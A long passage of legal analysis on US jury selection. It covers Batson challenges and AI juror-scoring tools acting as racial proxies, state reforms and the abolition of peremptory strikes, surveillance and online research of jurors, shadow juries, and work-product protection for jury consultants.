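The justices then compared one struck juror, Carolyn Wright, with white people the prosecutor had kept. The prosecutor said he struck Wright because she knew several defense witnesses and had worked at the same Wal-Mart as Flowers's father. But three white prospective jurors also knew many people involved in the case, and he had not asked any of them about it individually. He also wrongly stated that Wright had worked with one of Flowers's sisters. The justices did not decide whether any one of these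 facts would have been enough, but concluded that together they showed the trial judge had clearly erred in accepting the prosecutor's explanation.

The sixth trial began with 26 prospective jurors, six of them Black. By a rough calculation, six names drawn at random from the 26 would include five or more Black jurors only about once in 1,900 draws. Lawyers don't strike at random, and in a small town a lopsided pattern might have an innocent reason, such as that more of the Black residents knew the defendant's family. That is why the questions and the comparison with white jurors mattered so much.

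Most people who object to a strike have far less evidence. In the saw case, three of the fourteen people are Black, and three strikes chosen at random would remove at least two of them about 9 percent of the time, so a judge could not infer much from that result. The carpenter also has no earlier trials to cite, unless the manufacturer's lawyers have picked juries in similar suits and somebody kept records. The American Statistical Association's *Batson's Blind Spot* proposes auditing strikes across many trials, which could reveal patterns that no single trial would.

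Appeals are also slow. The Supreme Court decided Flowers's case 23 years after the 1996 murders. In *Miller-El v. Cockrell*, it ruled on a jury that lawyers had picked 17 years earlier.

### What may lawfully guide a strike

Lawyers may still use most of the information that consultants collect. Spahn, a lawyer who summarizes ethics opinions, lists age, marital status, disability and socioeconomic status among the permitted grounds for striking a juror. Courts disagree about religion and sexual orientation, and some states protect more groups than the federal Constitution does.

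| Ground for the strike | May a lawyer use it? |
|---|---|
| Race, ethnicity or sex | No |
| Religion or sexual orientation | Depends on the court and the state |
| Age, marital status, disability or socioeconomic status | Generally yes |
| Opinions and experiences that bear on the case | Generally yes |

The last row matters most to a consultant, because attitudes predict verdicts better than background does. The manufacturer may strike No. 7 for her opinion of lawsuits, and the carpenter may strike a juror for trusting government safety standards.

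But attitudes and experiences can differ between racial groups. In *State v. Holmes*, the Connecticut Supreme Court accepted fear or distrust of the police as a neutral reason for a strike under *Batson*, but it also set up a task force to study rules with unequal effects on different racial groups. A lawyer could sincerely strike everyone who distrusts the police, without considering race, and still remove far more Black people than white people. *Batson* forbids only purposeful discrimination. A judge can treat an unequal effect as evidence of a discriminatory purpose, but the effect alone doesn't make the strike unlawful.

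### When a score stands in for race

A scoring program can have this effect without anybody noticing. Suppose the manufacturer's model uses prospective jurors' zip codes, and ten of the 40 people in the venire live in the same zip code. Seven of those ten are Black, compared with only three of the other 30.

The model has learned from mock jurors that people in that zip code tend to favor injured plaintiffs, so it recommends using all three strikes on people who live there. If the lawyers follow the recommendation, they will remove 2.1 Black people on average, compared with 0.75 if they used the three strikes at random. The model's inputs did not include race, and the lawyers may never have looked at which answers produced the scores.

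The score is the same whether zip code predicts votes for a lawful reason or only because it is a rough substitute for race. A lawful reason might be that the area has many factory workers who have seen machines injure people's hands.

In *Stacking the Deck*, Serra (2026) found that commercial jury selection tools use apparently neutral information of this kind. Surnames can reveal ethnicity, and the way people write or speak can reveal class and culture. Serra also reports that the tools gave users advice on getting around *Batson* objections. A lawyer who follows such advice has a discriminatory purpose in the ordinary sense, though the other side would have trouble discovering this.

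The case is harder when the lawyer is honest. If the judge asks why he struck No. 7, he truthfully replies that the software gave her a bad score, so the judge can learn nothing from his manner. Comparing her with a white juror is also less useful than it was in *Flowers*, because a score may combine forty answers and the lawyer can nearly always point to some difference between two people. The judge could instead compare people with similar scores, but only if the lawyer handed over the scores, and he would probably object that they are work product.

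Serra's conclusion that delegating strikes to such models makes *Batson* obsolete is too strong as a general claim, because a program can be easier to examine than a lawyer's hunch. An expert with access to the model could change juror No. 7's zip code, leave her other answers alone and see whether her score moved. Nobody can run that test on a lawyer's memory of why he disliked a juror. But judges and opponents don't usually get access to the model, and a vendor may keep the details secret even from the lawyer who pays for the tool.

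The consultant could test the model for racial disparities before trial, since the mock jurors whose verdicts trained it have usually also reported their race. The consultant would check which of them the model would have struck and compare the rates for Black and white people. The next step would be to remove questions that might be proxies for race, one at a time, to see how much accuracy each adds. Dropping a few may reduce accuracy only slightly, since the models that outperformed consultants stayed fairly accurate with only half of the attitude questions.

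This would catch a zip code that adds nothing except a hint about race, but it wouldn't settle what to do about a relevant opinion that is more common in one racial group. In a discrimination suit, a lawyer has an obvious and lawful reason to care what prospective jurors think of diversity initiatives, and striking them for their answers could easily change the racial makeup of the jury.

Serra does not want to ban the tools, partly because they could give public defenders analysis that only rich clients could once afford. Serra instead proposes audits of the software, more generous challenges for cause, and a legal test based on the pattern of strikes rather than the lawyer's intent.

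### What lawyers must ask about the software

The ethics committee of the American Bar Association, a voluntary professional body, addressed these tools in Formal Opinion 517, issued in July 2025. The opinion interprets Model Rule 8.4(g), which prohibits conduct that a lawyer "knows or reasonably should know" is discrimination, with an exception for legitimate advocacy.

Under the committee's reading of that exception, a strike that violates *Batson* or another law can't be legitimate advocacy, but a strike that discriminates in a way the law allows, for example by age, does not break the rule. The committee thus added a professional penalty only for strikes that were already unlawful.

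The passages that Ethics Alarms reprints from the opinion deal with three sources of bad advice.

- **A client.** If the manufacturer tells its lawyer to keep Black people off the jury, the lawyer must refuse.
- **A jury consultant.** If the consultant's list looks discriminatory but comes with neutral reasons, the lawyer has a "duty of inquiry". The lawyer may make the strikes if the reasons turn out to be sincere and lawful, and may give those reasons to the judge. If a reasonably competent lawyer would see that they are a pretext, the lawyer must not follow the advice.
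- **Software.** A lawyer who uses an AI program to rank prospective jurors should do enough checking "to acquire a general understanding of the methodology".

The committee imagined a program that, without the lawyer's knowledge, ranks prospective jurors by race or sex and supplies neutral-sounding reasons for striking them. It thought the resulting strikes could conceivably count as purposeful discrimination even if the lawyer didn't intend to discriminate. Whether the lawyer also broke the ethics rule would depend on what a careful lawyer would have found out about the program.

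Blazejewski (2025), in *Navigating Jury Selection Ethics*, connects this with the association's earlier Opinion 512 on AI tools, which told lawyers to understand a tool's capabilities and limits or consult someone who does. Legal Tech Monitor's *Ethical Jury Selection in the AI Era* (2025) adds that lawyers should avoid a program if they have reason to believe its recommendations are unlawfully discriminatory.

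In the saw case, the manufacturer's lawyer should at least ask what information the program uses, what data it was trained on, whether it receives or infers anyone's race or sex, and whether anyone has compared its recommendations across groups. The last question is the most useful, but a lawyer could arguably gain a "general understanding" without asking it. A vendor might truthfully explain that its model weighs forty questionnaire answers and no racial data. The lawyer would then understand the method without knowing that most of the jurors the model recommends striking are Black.

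The opinion is also only advisory. A model rule binds lawyers only where a state has adopted it, and Herman notes in *Steve Herman Examines ABA's Formal Opinion on Discrimination in Jury Selection* that only some states have adopted this one. Maryland's version, quoted in The Daily Record, covers lawyers who "knowingly" show bias in a way that harms the administration of justice. A Maryland lawyer who did not know about a program's bias, but should have, may therefore be safe from discipline under that rule.

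A judge's finding of a *Batson* violation doesn't settle the disciplinary case either. According to the ABA Journal article *ABA ethics opinion addresses jury selection discrimination from consultants and AI technology*, discipline requires stronger proof, and the lawyer may be able to give a fuller explanation than there was time for in court.

### Washington and California look beyond intent

Washington's Supreme Court changed the test with General Rule 37, in force since April 2018. A lawyer or the judge can object to a strike without first showing evidence of discrimination, and the lawyer who made the strike must then give reasons. Under the official text from Washington Courts, the judge must deny the strike if "an objective observer could view race or ethnicity as a factor" in it, even if the lawyer had no discriminatory purpose. The rule defines this observer as someone who knows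 that unconscious and institutional biases have kept people off juries.

The judge must consider whether the lawyer questioned the struck person differently, whether the lawyer kept others who gave similar answers, and whether the reason given for the strike might be disproportionately associated with a race or ethnicity. The last factor addresses the zip code problem. If the manufacturer's lawyer explained that No. 7 lived in an area the software scored badly, the carpenter's lawyer would only have to show the area's racial or ethnic makeup, not what the programmer or the manufacturer's lawyer was thinking.

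The rule also treats some reasons as presumptively invalid because lawyers have often used them to discriminate. These include having been stopped by police and distrusting police, according to training slides from the National Association of Women Judges (NAWJ). The reason the Connecticut court accepted as neutral in *Holmes* is therefore presumptively invalid in Washington. The rule also stops lawyers from relying on vague, unverified claims about a person's demeanor, according to a Washington Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw.

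Appeal courts also review these rulings more closely than rulings under *Batson*, where they usually defer to the trial judge. In *State v. Bell*, excerpted in Hall Approved's *Washington Supreme Court, 2025* (2025), the trial judge rejected an objection partly because of his own impression of the juror's demeanor. The state's Supreme Court held that appeal judges should decide the question afresh, because it concerns what an objective observer could think.

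California followed with section 231.7 of its Code of Civil Procedure, which applied to criminal trials from 2022 and to civil trials from 2026. Dissatisfaction with *Batson* had been growing in the state. In *People v. Rhoades*, a death penalty case in which the prosecutor had struck several Black women, Justice Goodwin Liu noted that the California Supreme Court had not found a *Batson* violation in the strike of a Black juror for more than 30 years.

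California bars a strike if there is a substantial likelihood that an objectively reasonable person would view a protected trait as a factor in it. This is harder to satisfy than Washington's "could view" standard, but it covers more traits, including sex, sexual orientation and religion. California also treats a juror's neighborhood as a presumptively invalid reason for a strike, so a model that relied on zip codes would be of little use there.

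| | *Batson* | Washington | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| First showing of discrimination | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Test for refusing a strike | The lawyer discriminated on purpose | An observer could view race or ethnicity as a factor | A reasonable person would, with substantial likelihood, view a protected trait as a factor |
| Distrust of police as a reason | Can be neutral | Presumptively invalid | Presumptively invalid |

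Under these rules, a lawyer with a sincere and sensible reason to strike someone may still lose the strike because an observer could suspect that race played a part. But any challenge for cause against that person has already failed, so the judge has found no sufficient reason to think that person would be unfair. Losing a good strike seems a smaller harm than excluding someone because of race, especially as lawyers often use their strikes badly.

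It is less clear how judges should treat a score that combines many answers, none of them closely associated with race on its own. An observer told only the score could not judge whether race was a factor. A judge could reasonably refuse any strike explained only by a number, which would push lawyers toward models simple enough to explain.

### Abolishing peremptory strikes

Legislatures and courts can also abolish peremptory strikes. States are free to do so because, as the attorneys general's association notes, Americans have no constitutional right to them. Three jurisdictions provide the main examples.

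Parliament abolished peremptory challenges in England and Wales through the Criminal Justice Act 1988. Prosecutors there kept a limited power to ask a juror to "stand by", which sends the person to the back of the queue. Lawyers can still challenge jurors for cause, but they can rarely question them beforehand, so they have little information to base a challenge on.

Canada abolished peremptory challenges in September 2019. The change followed the acquittal of Gerald Stanley, a white farmer in Saskatchewan who had shot and killed Colten Boushie, a young Cree man. Stanley's lawyers had reportedly struck every prospective juror who appeared to be Indigenous. Pardeep Singh Chouhan, whose jury selection for a murder trial fell on the day the law took effect, argued that the change violated his right to an impartial jury. In *R v Chouhan* (2021), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the law. The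 lead opinion relied on the remaining protections, including random selection, challenges for cause, instructions to jurors about bias, and the judge's power to set a juror aside to maintain public confidence.

Arizona's Supreme Court ended peremptory strikes in civil and criminal trials from January 2022, making Arizona the first U.S. state to do so. The court also encouraged longer questioning of potential jurors, to give lawyers a better chance of finding grounds for a challenge for cause.

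Defense lawyers object that a defendant may have good reason to fear a prospective juror whom the judge won't remove. Suppose a prospective juror admits that she trusts police officers more than other witnesses but promises to be fair. Judges often accept such promises, although the rehabilitation experiments suggest that they do little to reduce bias. The defendant could still remove her with a strike. Lawyers for minority defendants also use strikes to seek a more diverse jury, and some of these lawyers in Canada argued that abolition would hurt the people it was supposed to help.

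This is a good argument for making challenges for cause easier to win, but a weaker one for keeping peremptory strikes. Prosecutors get strikes too, and may use them to remove the jurors a minority defendant most wants to keep.

The effects of abolition are hard to measure because each jurisdiction changed the rule for all its new trials at once, so researchers can't compare them with similar trials held at the same time under the old rule. The older Illinois experiment with struck jurors suggests that abolition might lead to a few more convictions, mostly in cases where the judge would have convicted too. The older study of strikes in civil trials suggests that abolition may do little for the average diversity of juries, though it would still prevent extreme cases like that of Flowers.

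A proper evaluation would compare jurors' race, the number of challenges for cause, the length of jury selection and the verdicts for several years before and after the change, both in the state that abolished strikes and in a neighboring state that kept them. Courts considering abolition could start collecting these records now.

### What profiling is worth without strikes

Abolishing strikes also removes most of the benefit a client gets from profiling prospective jurors, without banning the practice. When the venire is evenly divided, the manufacturer can use three well-chosen strikes to deprive the carpenter of his majority. Without strikes, it cannot use even the best predictions to remove anyone.

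Abolishing strikes has an advantage over regulating the software, because courts don't need to find out how each side chose which jurors to strike. A court that permits strikes but forbids biased scoring does need to find out, which may mean examining a secret model and a consultant's confidential advice.

Some of the value would remain, because lawyers could still use a profile to fit their arguments to the seated jurors, or to decide whom to question closely in the hope of a challenge for cause. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers already teaches the latter. The materials for its 2026 course on voir dire describe questionnaires that help build a record for such challenges, which the association considers increasingly important as courts scrutinize strikes more closely (NACDL, 2026). It advises lawyers to use the prospective juror's own words and to secure the challenge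 before the judge or prosecutor can get the juror to promise to be fair.

In Arizona, the manufacturer's lawyers might still ask No. 7 more questions because of a low score, but they could get her removed only if an answer convinced the judge she could not be fair.

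## Investigating real jurors and hiring shadow jurors

Once the judge has sworn in the jury for the saw case, the lawyers can no longer question or strike jurors. They still want to know how the jurors are reacting, because they have witnesses left to call and a closing argument to write. If the manufacturer secretly sent detectives to follow the jurors home, a court could hold the people responsible in contempt and jail them. But the manufacturer may pay people who resemble the jurors to sit in the public seats and describe their own reactions every evening. It is usually also allowed to read the jurors' public social media posts, although a judge can forbid this.

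### The detectives at Harry Sinclair's trial

In October 1927 the oil businessman Harry Sinclair went on trial in Washington, D.C., with Albert Fall, a former secretary of the interior. Prosecutors accused them of conspiring to defraud the government in the Teapot Dome affair, a scandal over leases of the navy's oil reserves. The judge let the jurors go home at night. A few hours after they took their oath, Sinclair told an associate, Henry Mason Day, to hire the William J. Burns detective agency to shadow them.

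The facts come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sinclair v. United States* (1929). About fifteen detectives assembled the next day. The agency assigned one to every juror except a man named Flora, whom a biographical sketch called "bull-headed". Each detective identified his juror in the courtroom and followed that juror whenever court was not in session, from early morning until as late as 3 a.m. After a few days most of the detectives left, and the rest concentrated on three jurors whose histories did not suggest strong character. They looked into the debts on one juror's home and tried to learn whether another had revealed his views. One detective falsely reported that the third had consulted a government representative.

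The judge declared a mistrial on November 2, partly because of the surveillance and partly because of a juror's misconduct. By then the detectives had written more than 200 daily reports.

Sinclair's side replied that he had feared his enemies would approach the jurors and wanted to catch them doing so. There was no evidence that any detective had spoken to a juror, or that any juror knew about the surveillance, though some were suspicious. The defendants argued that nobody could obstruct justice by watching people who didn't know they were being watched.

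The Supreme Court rejected this, holding that the test was the "reasonable tendency" of the acts to obstruct justice, whether or not they had influenced anyone. The justices pointed out that otherwise a litigant who tried to shoot a juror could escape punishment for contempt if an attendant stopped him and kept it secret until the trial was over. They thought that an average juror who merely suspected being followed could not judge calmly, and that people who expected such treatment would avoid jury service.

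The justices upheld jail sentences of six months for Sinclair and four for Day, and a $1,000 fine for W. Sherman Burns, who helped run the agency. They reversed the conviction of William J. Burns for lack of evidence. The defendants had offered many witnesses to show that the Justice Department also shadowed jurors. The justices replied that the department does not make the law, and that its violations would not excuse anyone else's.

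Sinclair's lawyers had collected biographical sketches of the jurors before the trial. Sinclair gave the sketches to Day, who passed them on to the agency's manager. The justices mentioned the sketches without criticizing them and punished nobody for compiling them. They did not rule that such files are lawful, but their response fits current practice, in which lawyers research the jury pool thoroughly and leave the seated jurors alone in person.

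The justices relied partly on *Toledo Newspaper Co. v. United States* (1918), which gave judges a broad power to punish contempt near their courts. The Supreme Court overruled that case in *Nye v. United States* (1941) and read "near" as physical closeness. A judge today might therefore be unable to use this power against a detective who followed a juror across town. A separate federal law punishes corrupt or threatening attempts to influence or impede a juror, but a prosecutor would have to prove the corrupt purpose or the threat.

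### Talking to jurors

The rules on contacting jurors are stricter than the rules on watching them. The American Bar Association's *Lawyer Reviewing Jurors' Internet Presence* (Formal Opinion 466, 2014) sets out Model Rule 3.5, which bars lawyers from using illegal means to influence jurors or prospective jurors. The rule also bars lawyers from communicating privately with them during the case unless the law or a court order allows it. After the judge discharges the jury, a lawyer may ask jurors for an interview unless the law or a court order forbids it, but must leave alone anyone who doesn't want to talk.

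A lawyer can't get around the rule by using a jury consultant or anyone else. In a South Carolina case, a non-lawyer on a prosecutor's jury selection team phoned a prospective juror's home, and the state's supreme court held the prosecutor responsible.

Private contact can also undo a verdict. In *Remmer v. United States* (1954), an unnamed person had told a juror in a tax evasion trial that the juror could profit by favoring the defendant. The juror told the judge, who told the prosecutors, and the FBI investigated without the defendant's knowledge. The U.S. Supreme Court held that private contact with a juror about a pending criminal case is presumptively prejudicial, so the government must show that it did no harm. The justices were also concerned about the FBI's visit, because an investigation during the trial was bound to make an impression on the juror.

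Contact with a juror doesn't automatically lead to a new trial. In *Smith v. Phillips* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a hearing at which the defendant can try to prove bias is enough. But Prison Legal News reported in July 2026 that a court had applied *Remmer* in reversing the murder convictions of Alex Murdaugh, a South Carolina lawyer who had accused the court clerk of trying to influence the jury.

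### Looking jurors up online

Jury consultants can now learn about a juror online much faster than a detective could by following them. In Opinion 466, the American Bar Association's ethics committee decided that reading what a juror has left open to the public online does not count as communicating with the juror. The committee compared it to driving down a prospective juror's street to see what the neighborhood is like. Asking for access to a private page does count, because it is like stopping the car and asking to look inside the house.

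| What the manufacturer's team does | Does Rule 3.5 allow it? |
|---|---|
| Reads a prospective juror's public posts before jury selection | Yes |
| Keeps reading a seated juror's public posts during the trial | Yes |
| Views a profile on a network that tells the juror who looked | Yes, according to the ABA committee; no, according to New York City's bar association, if the lawyer knows the network will send a notice |
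| Sends a juror a friend request, or has the consultant send one | No |

These answers apply unless the judge orders otherwise. The committee urged judges and lawyers to discuss the matter before trial and suggested that judges tell jurors during orientation that lawyers may look them up.

The comparison with a drive down the street works better for prospective jurors than for seated ones. Sinclair and Day received jail sentences for hiring detectives to watch jurors, even though the detectives didn't speak to them. The committee's comparison deals only with whether a lawyer has communicated with a juror, and Sinclair and Day's offense did not depend on communication. There are still good reasons to treat online reading more leniently, since a juror has chosen to publish a post, at least in theory, and nobody feels threatened by a reader they can't see. But a juror in the saw case might well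 feel followed if she got a notice every evening that the manufacturer's lawyer had viewed her profile. The New York County Lawyers' Association warned that such notices might influence how a juror behaves in the trial.

Lawyers who don't search also take a risk. Missouri's supreme court requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to check prospective jurors' past lawsuits in the state's online case records. In a Kentucky criminal case, *Sluss v. Commonwealth*, two jurors had given false answers about their relationships to the victim's mother. Both were her friends on Facebook, and one had denied having an account.

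During a trial, a lawyer may discover that a juror is posting about the case. The ABA committee concluded that the lawyer must act if the juror's conduct is criminal or fraudulent, and tell the court if necessary, but it found the duty unclear for lesser misconduct. So in some places, a lawyer is free to say nothing about a juror who breaks the rules but seems to favor the lawyer's client.

These searches have also become faster. Nick Kosiavelon, a defense lawyer in Massachusetts, told Insurance Journal about a brain-injury trial in May 2026 against Morgan & Morgan, a national injury firm. He said that within an hour of seeing the list of prospective jurors, the firm's lawyers seemed to have each person's social media posts, property records, education and employment on their laptops, and quickly decided whom to exclude. Kosiavelon didn't know what software they were using, and the magazine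 could not reach the firm for comment, so this is one opponent's impression. Nothing in his account suggests a violation of Rule 3.5. Property records are public, and a lawyer can now look up a juror's mortgage, as Sinclair's detectives did, without anyone going near the juror.

### Judge Alsup's order in *Oracle v. Google*

A search can also help a lawyer persuade a juror, which worried William Alsup, a federal judge in California, more than the risk of contact. In 2016, before Oracle's copyright trial against Google, both sides asked for a two-page questionnaire for prospective jurors. One side wanted an extra day to study the answers and the other wanted two. Alsup (2016) recounts in *Oracle America, Inc. v. Google Inc.* that he wondered why two pages would take so long, and eventually realized that the lawyers wanted the names and addresses so their teams could search the internet. When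 he asked, they admitted it.

Alsup gave three reasons to restrict the searches.

- **Jurors might copy the lawyers.** He would be telling them not to look up the case, and they would find it hard to accept a rule that bound only them. A search for "Oracle v. Google" produced nearly a million hits, and both companies had at some point hired online commentators to promote their side.
- **Lawyers might flatter individual jurors.** If a search showed that a juror's favorite book was *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a lawyer could build a copyright argument around it. The judge would not see what was going on, because he would not have the lawyers' files.
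- **Jurors deserve privacy.** They had not chosen public life, and many people don't understand their own privacy settings.

He considered a complete ban but was reluctant to impose one, because anyone in the public seats could then know more about the jurors than the lawyers did. Instead he asked both sides to agree to a ban and offered them more time for voir dire if they did. Google was willing as long as the ban applied equally, but Oracle was unwilling at first.

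If they refused, each side would have to tell the prospective jurors exactly what it planned to search, and the jurors would then get a few minutes to change their privacy settings on their phones. The lawyers could search only what they had disclosed. They would have to keep an exact record of everything they viewed and report any apparent misconduct by a juror, even one who seemed to favor their side. The two companies chose the ban, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jury Selection 2.0*.

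Alsup also prohibited personal appeals to jurors, even when the lawyer didn't name the juror. His examples all concern tastes that lawyers discover through searches, so it is less clear what he would have done about a juror who mentioned a favorite book aloud in voir dire. The judge and the other side would at least know about the book, and could object if a lawyer mentioned it in closing argument.

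The order bound only the parties in one trial, and other courts have ruled differently. A New Jersey appeals court held in 2010 that a judge was wrong to stop a lawyer from looking up prospective jurors just because the lawyer hadn't warned the other side. But in a Michigan case involving a violent criminal group, the judge kept the jurors' names secret, even though defense lawyers wanted them so they could monitor social media.

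Alsup's approach seems better than either extreme for a case like the saw suit. Lawyers could still look for evidence that a juror had lied. The venire would know about the searches, and a lawyer who used a juror's hobbies to win her over would be breaking a court order. That order would be hard to enforce, because a lawyer could always say that an analogy to the juror's hobby was a coincidence.

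### How a shadow jury works

A shadow jury lets a litigant learn how ordinary people see the trial as it unfolds, without investigating the real jurors any further. Practitioners describe much the same procedure but differ somewhat on numbers.

1. **Recruit and match.** Before the trial, the consultant assembles perhaps 30 people who would qualify for jury service. Once the real jury is seated, the consultant chooses those who best match the jurors' age, sex, race and income. Rudolph and Trask (2010), in *Out of the Shadows, Into the Jury Box*, recommend five or six people. Others use as few as three or as many as twelve. The consultant must exclude anyone who knows a real juror.
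2. **Hide who is paying.** People who know which side hired them tend to favor it because they want to please. The consultant who looks after them therefore stays away from the trial team in the courthouse. Rudolph and Trask warn that even a meaningful look from a lawyer can give the game away.
3. **Show them only what the jury hears.** When the judge sends the jury out so that the lawyers can argue about evidence, the shadow jurors leave as well. They must not read about the case or discuss it with anyone else.
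4. **Question them every day.** After court, the consultant interviews each person separately or hands out a short questionnaire. Which witnesses did they believe? What confused them? How would they vote if the trial ended today?
5. **Report to the lawyers overnight.** If the shadow jurors in the saw case didn't understand why the guard was expensive to redesign, the manufacturer's lawyers can have the next engineer explain it with a diagram.
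6. **Decide how to finish.** Some consultants let the shadow jury deliberate after the evidence. Others collect individual verdicts, or send everyone home before closing arguments.

Hsieh's *Shadow juries* describes a Pennsylvania trial over injuries to a baby at birth. Twelve shadow jurors sat in court without knowing that they were working for the plaintiffs. They cared most about a piece of evidence that the lawyers had not considered their strongest, so the lawyers changed their questions and had new graphics made during the trial. The real jury awarded $78.5 million.

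Shadow jurors' pay is modest. *You and your shadow jury can make beautiful music together*, a guide by the consultant Campanini, gives a rate of $100 to $250 a person per day, usually with a bonus for staying to the end. Six people at the top rate would cost $7,500 for a five-day week, before the consultant's fee. Another consultant told Hsieh that the whole service cost $8,000 to $15,000 a week. Both articles are old, so prices are probably higher now. A month of trial would cost less than many litigants spend on preparation, but far more than the carpenter could easily afford.

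### From IBM to the video feed

The use of shadow jurors began in the late 1970s, when IBM was defending an antitrust suit. Its lawyers were desperate to know what the jury was thinking, according to *Bringing Objectivity Into Settlement Decisions* (Speckart, 2021). They asked a marketing professor at the University of Southern California to recruit people who resembled the jurors to sit in the courtroom each day and answer questions each evening.

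IBM particularly wanted to know whether people with no technical background could follow the evidence. According to an abstract of Vinson's *Shadow Jury* (1982), the company employed the shadow jurors full-time and trained them intensively. Many decided early in the trial and then looked for support in later evidence. Vinson also found that the lawyers often forgot they were talking to laypeople.

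Some shadow jurors now watch by video. U.S. Legal Support's *Are remote shadow juries the future of jury research?* describes what was apparently the first remote shadow jury, which the consulting firm DecisionQuest ran in 2022. Eight people logged in every night of a trial lasting several weeks, watched a recording of the day's testimony, and filled in a survey. The firm had cut everything the real jury had not heard from the recordings. After the closing arguments, the shadow jurors discussed the case together for the first time, as the real jurors were doing.

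The firm had deliberately included a couple of people whose profiles suggested they would dislike its client's case. They did, which was useful because the client was paying to hear criticism. Editing out the lawyers' arguments made outside the jury's presence also saved a lot of time, since these can easily take up a third of a trial.

A post on JD Supra suggests showing a video panel the trial on a delay so that the consultant can pause it and ask questions, which isn't possible with shadow jurors in the courtroom. It also suggests giving the panel extra information that the lawyers are considering introducing in court. The manufacturer could, for instance, show them an internal memo about the guard and see whether it did more harm than good. But those shadow jurors would then know something the real jury did not, so their later reactions would be a worse guide to the jury's. A careful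 consultant would show the memo to only half of them, or to a fresh group.

All of this requires a recording of the trial. Federal trial courts generally don't allow cameras, so in the saw case the shadow jurors would probably have to sit in the courtroom.

### How much the reports are worth

Nearly all the published evidence on shadow juries comes from people who sell them or have won a trial with one. Rudolph and Trask, who run shadow juries, report that theirs have usually agreed with the real ones, but add that shadow juries are not meant to predict verdicts. After its 2022 trial, DecisionQuest interviewed the only two of the six jurors who agreed to talk. The firm's own staff compared their answers with the shadow jurors' and found that both groups had reacted to the evidence and the witnesses in much the same way.

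Matching shadow jurors to real jurors by age, sex, race and income is less useful than it looks, because these traits predict verdicts poorly. A 60-year-old white woman with a middle income may think nothing like the juror she was hired to match. Matching on attitudes would be better where a questionnaire has revealed them. Long trials make matching harder, because the people who can spare five weeks are mostly retired or at home.

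The groups are also tiny. Suppose people in the district are evenly divided over whether the manufacturer's engineer is honest. A random panel of six would still split at least five to one about 22 percent of the time. A lawyer who heard that five of six shadow jurors distrusted the engineer might drop a good witness.

The daily interviews may change the shadow jurors as well. A real juror should keep an open mind until deliberations, but a shadow juror has to give an opinion every evening, and people tend to defend opinions they have stated. Rudolph and Trask tell consultants to watch for this. Separate interviews also can't show what happens when a forceful juror tries to persuade the others.

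Like mock jurors, shadow jurors know that their verdict has no consequences. In the Pennsylvania trial, the real jury deliberated on damages for 15 hours, while the shadow jury took an hour or two and awarded more. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Daniel Weinstock, had hired the shadow jury because he expected settlement offers during the trial and didn't want to turn down an eight-figure offer unless he was confident of winning a large award. An estimate that is too high is dangerous for that purpose because it encourages a plaintiff to refuse a good offer. The high estimate did no harm here because the real award was enormous too.

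Shadow juries are therefore more useful for finding problems than for measuring support. If four of six attentive people think the engineer said the opposite of what he meant, the lawyers should have him explain it again, whatever the other jurors in the district might think. But the manufacturer's lawyers learn very little from hearing that four of the six would vote for their client.

Consultants could test how reliable the reports are by running two separate shadow juries at the same trial and comparing their answers each evening. If the panels often disagreed, at least one of them would be a poor guide to the real jury. The Pennsylvania plaintiffs paid for twelve people, enough for two panels of six, so the test need not cost much more than some clients already spend.

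### What keeps a shadow jury lawful

There seems to be no leading court decision on whether a litigant may hire a shadow jury. The practice rests on the ordinary principles that trials are open to the public and that people who attend may tell others what they thought. Unlike Sinclair's jurors, shadow jurors know that someone is studying them and have agreed to take part. The real jurors can do their work without anyone following them.

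Using shadow jurors depends on keeping them apart from the real jurors. Rudolph and Trask cite a 2009 trial involving the accounting firm Ernst & Young that nearly collapsed after a seated juror spoke to a shadow juror, who was apparently a friend. They also mention a shadow juror who lost the job and protested with flyers outside a federal courthouse, where real jurors might have seen him and learned that people had been paid to act as shadow jurors.

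A real juror might also notice six people who get up whenever the jury does. If she realized that one of them had been chosen to match her, she could feel watched, much as the Supreme Court feared in 1929, even though nobody had followed her. Campanini suggests spreading shadow jurors around the courtroom and using fewer of them if it is small.

Rudolph and Trask advise telling the judge and the other side about the shadow jury in advance, and asking the judge to forbid any mention of it or the consultant in front of the real jurors. This is sensible because a judge who knows about the arrangement can keep the shadow jurors and real jurors in separate hallways, and is less likely to suspect jury tampering if something goes wrong.

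### What the other side can find out

The carpenter's lawyers would like to read the shadow jury's reports on the manufacturer's case and to know what the jury consultant told the manufacturer's engineer before he testified. The leading decision on requests for such information involves a consultant who later became famous as the television host Dr. Phil.

Chief Judge Anthony Scirica wrote the opinion in *In re Cendant Corporation Securities Litigation* (2003) for the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Investors had sued Cendant and its auditor, Ernst & Young, over alleged accounting fraud. After those claims settled, the two defendants kept suing each other. Cendant's lawyers questioned Simon Wood, a former Ernst & Young auditor, under oath. They asked whether he had met Phillip McGraw of Courtroom Sciences, whether McGraw had advised him on how to behave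 as a witness, and whether he had rehearsed his testimony. Ernst & Young's lawyers objected that these meetings were confidential.

A retired judge supervising the exchange of evidence allowed questions about when the meetings took place, how long they lasted, who attended and what they were for, but not about what McGraw had said or whether Wood had practiced.

The trial judge disagreed and allowed questions about the meetings. He believed work product protection covered legal preparation by lawyers and their close assistants. He thought a jury consultant told witnesses to spruce up and look a certain way, which he considered "the cosmetic applied" rather than legal advice.

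The appeals court reversed him. The federal rule on work product expressly covers a party's consultants, and lawyers can't prepare a case without help from non-lawyers. Ernst & Young's lawyers had discussed their theories and strategy with McGraw and given him documents that reflected their thinking, so questions about his advice would expose that thinking.

Scirica explained that the rule has two levels of protection.

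| Type of material | When the other side can get it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work product, such as documents prepared for the case | If it has a substantial need for the material and can't get an equivalent without undue hardship |
| Opinion work product, meaning the thoughts, conclusions and legal theories of a lawyer or other representative | Only in rare and exceptional circumstances |

The conversations with McGraw belonged in the second row, and Cendant had not shown exceptional circumstances. It conceded that it was not accusing anyone of inventing testimony. The court noted that such an accusation might have overcome the protection.

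The appeals court did let Cendant ask Wood whether he had practiced or rehearsed his expected testimony, though it wanted the trial judge to keep such questions narrow. Judge Leonard Garth agreed with the result but would have kept the retired judge's stricter limits. He also thought attorney-client privilege, a separate protection for confidential legal advice, covered the meetings, because nobody could isolate the consultant's comments from the client's conversation with his lawyer.

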